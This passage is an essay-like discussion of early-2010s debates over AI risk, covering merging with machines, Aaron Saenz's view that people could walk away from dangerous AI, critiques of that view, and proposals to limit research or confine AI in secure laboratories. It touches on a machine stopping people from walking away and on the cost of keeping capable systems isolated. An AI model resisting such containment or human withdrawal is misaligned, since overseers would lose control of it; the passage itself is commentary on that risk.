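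Fish's point about the Neanderthals is relevant to merging, though he did not make that connection. The Neanderthals merged with a more successful population, and what survives of them is a small share of other people's DNA.

Aaron Saenz of Singularity Hub, a site that mostly reported on new technology, also hoped that joining the machines might save people. "We cannot control intelligence," he wrote, noting that armies already build drones that break Asimov's laws on purpose. Yet he was not worried about a robot apocalypse, and thought films about one merely expressed the anxieties of their time. He thought people would be wise enough to walk away from machine intelligence if it turned out to be Armageddon, and would find a way to become part of it if it proved "all-consuming".

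The New Atlantis rightly called this a "transhumanist magic wand". Saenz's main evidence was that humanity had not yet wiped itself out, which would be true even if it were about to. People can also walk away from a machine only if it does not stop them, which is a kind of control.

### Limits on research

Kurzweil opposed the broad restrictions that Bill Joy wanted, partly because he thought a ban would drive the work underground. Saenz's remark about drones supports the same view, since governments that want weapons will not limit themselves to harmless machines. Anissimov's employer was alarmed about the danger but preferred Friendly AI to a ban.

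The sceptics at Asilomar came closest to proposing a limit. Horvitz told The New York Times that researchers might do some of their work in a high-security laboratory. Paul Berg, who had organised the biologists' 1975 meeting, advised AI researchers to talk to the public early, before opinions hardened as they had over genetically modified food.

A secure laboratory is much the same as the closed network Munkittrick relied on. It would work best for an experimental machine that nobody needed to use. AI companies make money by connecting their machines to customers, so keeping a system isolated costs its owner more as the system becomes more capable.
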